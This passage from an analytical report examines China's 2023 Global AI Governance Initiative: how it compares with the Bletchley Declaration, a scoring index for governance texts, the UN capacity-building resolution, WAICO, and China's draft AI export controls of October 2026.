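| Sovereignty | Respect for other countries' sovereignty and laws | No mention of sovereignty, but room for different "national circumstances" |
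| Access to technology | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source terms, no supply-chain barriers | Nothing on open source, chips or trade restrictions |
| Forum | Discussions at the UN on a new institution | Existing forums, further AI Safety Summits and a research network |

The largest difference is over frontier risk. The Declaration defines frontier AI mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The initiative calls for a general system of risk-based testing but does not single out any kind of model or mention catastrophe.

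So China accepted a stronger statement about extreme risks than it had published two weeks before. It is hard to know how strongly it believed that statement. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) reported that several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-authored a 26 October call for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that they had cleared it with officials. Drexel said this could mean that Beijing shared the concern, or that it saw other benefits in joining the safety discussion, such as gaining time for its own AI development.

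The initiative is more categorical about human control, because its "always" allows no exceptions. The Declaration explains the problem better, connecting loss of control to "alignment with human intent", meaning whether a system does what people want. Neither text sets out how to check that a system is under human control.

China also agreed to three mentions of human rights, which the initiative's English text does not mention. This was probably a small concession, because the Declaration twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which is close to China's usual position that each country should regulate in its own way. One of those passages is about classifying risks, so it also fits the tiered management in the fifth proposal.

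The omissions made agreement easier, because Washington would not have accepted a clause against export restrictions and Beijing would not have accepted one endorsing them. The Declaration mentions the UN only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals, so China did not have to choose between the summits and a UN institution.

### Scoring the difference

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences across fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions. They focus on WAICO, which China proposed in 2025, and treat the initiative as its precursor. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

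They read a public founding document for each case and scored its emphasis on seven groups of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the groups go into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The initiative scores +1.5, and the Bletchley summit, with its Declaration, scores −1.0. This order is plausible because sovereignty and access to technology are prominent in the initiative, while safety is prominent in the Declaration. But the scores rest on the judgment of Guey and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether different coders would agree.

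The index also has three positive terms and only two negative ones, so an evenly balanced text with full marks on all five would score +1 instead of zero. The initiative is only half a point from +1, and Bletchley is two points away.

The paper's results table also gives only the total score, which very different texts could share. The initiative would get +1.5 with full marks for sovereignty, development and openness, and 1.5 out of 2 for rights and safety. It would get the same total with half marks for the first three and zero for rights and safety, as a text with no content on safety might. The first breakdown is much closer to the truth, because the initiative includes proposals on testing, human control, privacy and discrimination.

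Some individual scores are also questionable. Bletchley gets 0 on a separate 0-to-2 scale for emphasis on closing the global AI divide, which seems too low. The Declaration refers to "bridging the digital divide" and to helping developing countries strengthen their capacity, though the passage is short and vague.

### Governing together without developing together

At the briefing of 24 November 2023, Gao Lin of the CAC used the complaint about barriers to make an argument about governance: "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" (translation by Geopolitechs). The state television report does not include a longer explanation, but the argument has some force, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has reason to suspect that rules written by the countries withholding them are another way to keep it behind.

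Another official at the briefing, Liu Bochao of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, spoke of cooperation in less conditional terms. Liu welcomed the AI dialogue that China and the United States had agreed to at a summit that month, and said the ministry would explore cooperation with the American side. The new chip rules had taken effect eight days before the briefing.

The best American reply came at Bletchley, in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*. "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions," said Raimondo (2023), who pointed out that the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age. She did not mention the chip controls, but her argument answers Gao's question, because rivals can agree on how to prevent a shared danger without sharing the technology behind it.

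Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who doubts that export controls will be enough to govern AI, gave Henshall the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on while on bad terms. The example supports more than one side, because the treaty also promised other countries access to peaceful nuclear technology, the kind of bargain Gao seemed to want.

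Drexel was pessimistic about cooperation but suggested that the controls might even encourage it. If China's leaders decided that they could not keep up because of the restrictions, they might push for strict international safety rules to slow the United States down. That is speculative, but Bletchley is evidence for Raimondo's view. Two weeks after Washington tightened the controls, China and the United States both agreed to a statement about frontier AI, although it fell far short of joint governance.

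## How the initiative has been used since November 2023

The CAC began using the initiative during the Bletchley summit. At a conference held by the standards committee TC260 from 1 to 4 November 2023, Gao Lin of the CAC set out four uses for the text. According to SESEC, Gao wanted to treat it as a guiding framework for writing standards, make it a key part of international exchanges, organise research and discussion on it at major events, and promote it on various platforms. Only the first of these could change how anyone builds or tests AI, since the other three are publicity.

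TC260 acted on the first in 2024 with its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in 2025. Such a framework is the obvious place to define the risk levels missing from proposal 5, but the 2024 version evidently did not settle them, since China was still only "exploring" tiered management in July 2025.

Abroad, China has made most use of proposal 11, especially the part about helping developing countries.

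### Proposal 11 at the United Nations

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI "capacity-building", meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data or infrastructure to use AI. China linked the resolution to the initiative that October, during a discussion of emerging technologies at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its delegation called aid to developing countries one of the initiative's core elements, said China had proposed the resolution with those countries' demands in mind, and counted 143 co-sponsors (China's delegation to the OPCW, 2024, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*).

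The resolution's adoption by consensus is the closest the initiative has come to worldwide endorsement. No member, including the United States, insisted on a vote. But the resolution is not binding, and China linked it only to the initiative's clause on aid. A country could co-sponsor the resolution and still reject what proposal 4 says about exclusive groups and coercive measures.

Proposal 11 does not specify who should provide the aid. China partly answered that in September 2024, when it presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a UN meeting it hosted with Zambia. The plan lists ten actions that China itself would take, covering infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety.

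The early results for which China has given numbers are small. A course on AI and chemistry that the Chinese government and the OPCW ran in Shanghai in June 2025 had 39 trainees from 28 countries, according to the delegation's later statement to the OPCW, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*.

China released a progress report on the plan in October 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, said at the time that all countries should obtain the basic capability to develop AI independently. His statement favours the stronger reading of "equal rights" in proposal 4, under which others must supply what a country lacks, though he did not say that anyone has a duty to do so.

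### The Action Plan and WAICO

In July 2025 China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, and on the same day Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the initiative a "blueprint" for global AI governance and presented the plan as a way to turn international consensus into action.

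Ma gave WAICO three goals, two of which come more or less directly from the initiative. WAICO would help developing countries build capacity, as in proposal 11. It would also coordinate national rules and standards, gradually and with respect for countries' different policies, which is close to the wording of proposal 9.

The other goal is more commercial. Ma wanted a "platform connecting supply with demand" that would break down barriers to cross-border flows, and hoped to use China's head start in AI, particularly Shanghai's. The initiative calls for sharing technology but contains nothing about matching buyers with sellers. Chinese companies would probably be among the main sellers.

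Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Another eight countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed at the end of the month, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first to ratify it. By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

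WAICO is not yet a working organisation. In June 2026 Guey and colleagues scored AI bodies on whether they had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and gave the proposed WAICO one point out of five. It has since gained a founding treaty and a list of members, but in November the foreign ministry still described the organisation's work as preparation. The main unknowns are who will fund it and how it will make decisions.

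### Is WAICO the institution in proposal 11?

In proposal 11, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO is an international institution concerned with governing AI, but that alone does not show that it resulted from the proposal.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) relays a report in which the business magazine Caixin instead described WAICO as part of a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system".

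WAICO grew out of the initiative, since Chinese officials constantly cite the text when they explain the organisation. But it is not a UN body. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an "independent" organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which it can do without answering to the UN. China proposed WAICO at a conference it hosted and gathered the signatures in a Chinese city.

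China says WAICO and the UN's work are complementary. Ma promised in 2025 that China would support the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and that WAICO would add to the UN's efforts. This is consistent with proposal 11, because supporting discussions at the UN does not rule out building an institution elsewhere. However, the UN institution is still only under discussion, while WAICO, in Shanghai, has a treaty.

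A year later, Xi's own wording was weaker. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his speech opening the 2026 conference, asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations". An important role is less than a main channel, though it would be unwise to read much into one phrase.

### Xi's pledges of July 2026

Xi used the same speech to list what had followed from the initiative: the UN resolution, the capacity-building plan, a scheme for international cooperation on applying AI, and WAICO. He then made three promises for the next five years:

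- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars.
- Centres for applying AI, developed with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the main regional bodies of South-East Asia, the Arab world, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean.
- An AI weather-warning system, MAZU, for 30 countries.

Xi's offer of 5,000 places on courses over five years is more specific than anything in the initiative, and anyone can check in 2031 whether China has delivered. The offer is modest, however. If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would send seven or eight people a year. Xi did not say how long the courses would last, and he offered no computing power, which may be what many of these countries lack most.

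The speech also shows which parts of the initiative China prefers to repeat. It includes the people-centred approach, humanity's common values and the demand that AI be "always under human control", but doesn't mention military AI, which is the subject of a clause in proposal 3.

### Open models and a blocked website

China's record is strongest on the open-source clause of proposal 4. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) describes the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, it was the largest open model in the world at the time. DeepSeek has also published its V4-Pro model under a licence that permits almost any use.

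Companies made these releases and had their own reasons to, such as winning users abroad, so it is hard to say how much the initiative contributed. But the government could have prevented the releases and did not. Developers in Nairobi can now use models they could never afford to train.

The initiative's open-source clause has no exception for dangerous systems. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued about this with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at an event in Paris in February 2025. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she reports Bengio's worry that bad actors could misuse open models. Fu accepts that openness carries risks, but thinks it also helps people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and she worries more about the opacity of some large companies' models. She is right that openness helps people find weaknesses, but this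 doesn't help much once someone has downloaded a dangerous model, because the developer cannot take the copy back.

The clause fits less well with what China does at home. When ChinaTalk published Huang's essay on the initiative in 2023, an editor added that the call for open source was "particularly awkward" because the CAC had recently banned Hugging Face. Developers worldwide share AI models on Hugging Face, an American website, and DeepSeek published V4-Pro there. The site is about as close as anything comes to the open sharing that proposal 4 describes.

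China could defend the ban by citing proposal 2 of its own text, which requires foreign suppliers to obey local law. But by that argument, the open-source clause protects only the sharing that each government already allows.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

The harder test of proposal 4 came on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three of them concern AI. The table combines details of the draft from Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) with the commerce ministry's answers to reporters.

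| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Models trained on China's "core data"; powerful AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that generates malicious code |
| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that reach 10²⁶ computing operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten; AI that helps find software flaws |
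| Near-automatic licence | Releasing AI technology as open source; running Chinese-owned computing centres abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| No control | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use through apps, websites or programming interfaces |

A Kenyan bank that wants to use a Chinese model, for example, could still download Kimi K3, which is above the size limit but already public, or use a closed model through an app. A copy of a closed model above the limit would need a licence to run on the bank's own servers. Rong gives Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as an example of such a model.

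The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have published a final list by early December. In the meantime, exporters must register any listed technology before they transfer it, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it.

This is difficult to reconcile with proposal 4, in which China speaks of equal rights to develop and use AI and opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Here China alone decides what other countries may have. Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft also covers the design of some AI chips. Chips are the part of the supply chain China has complained about most.

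The commerce ministry defends the revision as routine and aimed at no country, and says other major economies have export controls too. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) also reports the ministry's claim that the exemptions reflect "a tiered and categorized management approach", which is the language of proposal 5. In its longer statement, the ministry adds that the controls on malicious code will help keep AI under human control, an aim that also comes from proposal 5.

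Some of this is persuasive. Software that writes its own attack code is dangerous in anyone's hands, and proposal 3 calls for keeping AI from terrorists and criminals. The draft also includes thresholds, which proposal 5 lacked. But a size limit of 2 trillion parameters has little to do with stopping terrorists, especially when a model above it is already free to download. The limit looks more like a way to protect a commercial and strategic lead.

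The United States also justifies its chip controls on security grounds. In July Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Three months later his government was citing national security to restrict AI exports. A third country has no obvious way to tell a proper use of the concept from an overstretched one.

The two sets of controls are still far from equivalent. The American rules target sales to China, and chips, unlike AI models, cannot be downloaded. China's draft applies to every destination and leaves open the main ways foreigners use Chinese AI. So far China has departed from the principle of proposal 4 more than it has reduced anyone's access.

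The break could become more serious because the exemption for open technology covers only what is already public. Releasing a new model counts as an export, even if the licence is close to automatic. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. That speed is reassuring, but the state now has an opportunity to block a release, and it may want one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

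The commerce ministry also promised easier exports for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making among WAICO's members. Yuyuan Tantian lists this preference among the draft's merits, yet it criticises Washington for sorting countries into camps and says that China regulates the act of exporting instead. The preference also sorts countries, because non-members would get Chinese technology on worse terms than members. WAICO is open to new members, however, so it is not an "exclusive group" in the sense of proposal 4.

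### A company that left China

China has also blocked an American takeover of an AI company. Rong describes how Manus, the maker of a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's investment-security office prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and told the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

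The Chinese argument is that Manus had developed its technology in China and was using Singapore as a shell to sell it to a large American company. Proposal 2 of the initiative calls on suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, but the initiative has no rule about which government has authority over a company that moves. In practice, Beijing treated technology developed in China as still subject to Chinese control after the developers had left.

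### How other governments responded

Developing countries have been somewhat receptive. The UN resolution attracted 143 co-sponsors, while WAICO has 38 members. The difference is not surprising, because joining an organisation may cost money and harm relations with the United States, while co-sponsoring a resolution does neither. WAICO is also only a few months old.

The appeal is easy to see because, as Natorski notes, only a few states take an active part in the most important international work on AI governance, which leaves much of the world without a say. Guey and colleagues add that Western-led bodies tend to admit countries that share certain values, whereas any sovereign state could join WAICO under its proposed design. The drawback, in their view, is that such a broad membership would agree less on values.

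The members' explanations for joining WAICO have little to do with the quarrel between China and the United States. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), the Ethiopian government cites its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation on technology. A government can want these from China without sharing China's view of sovereignty or export controls. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further, saying that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

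Judging by the published names, most rich Western countries have not joined. The 18 members named by Chinese officials and in press reports include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no G7 or European Union country.

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly instead. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. That agreement is much narrower than proposal 5, where China wants AI to stay under human control "always", but it specifies a decision that a machine must not take.
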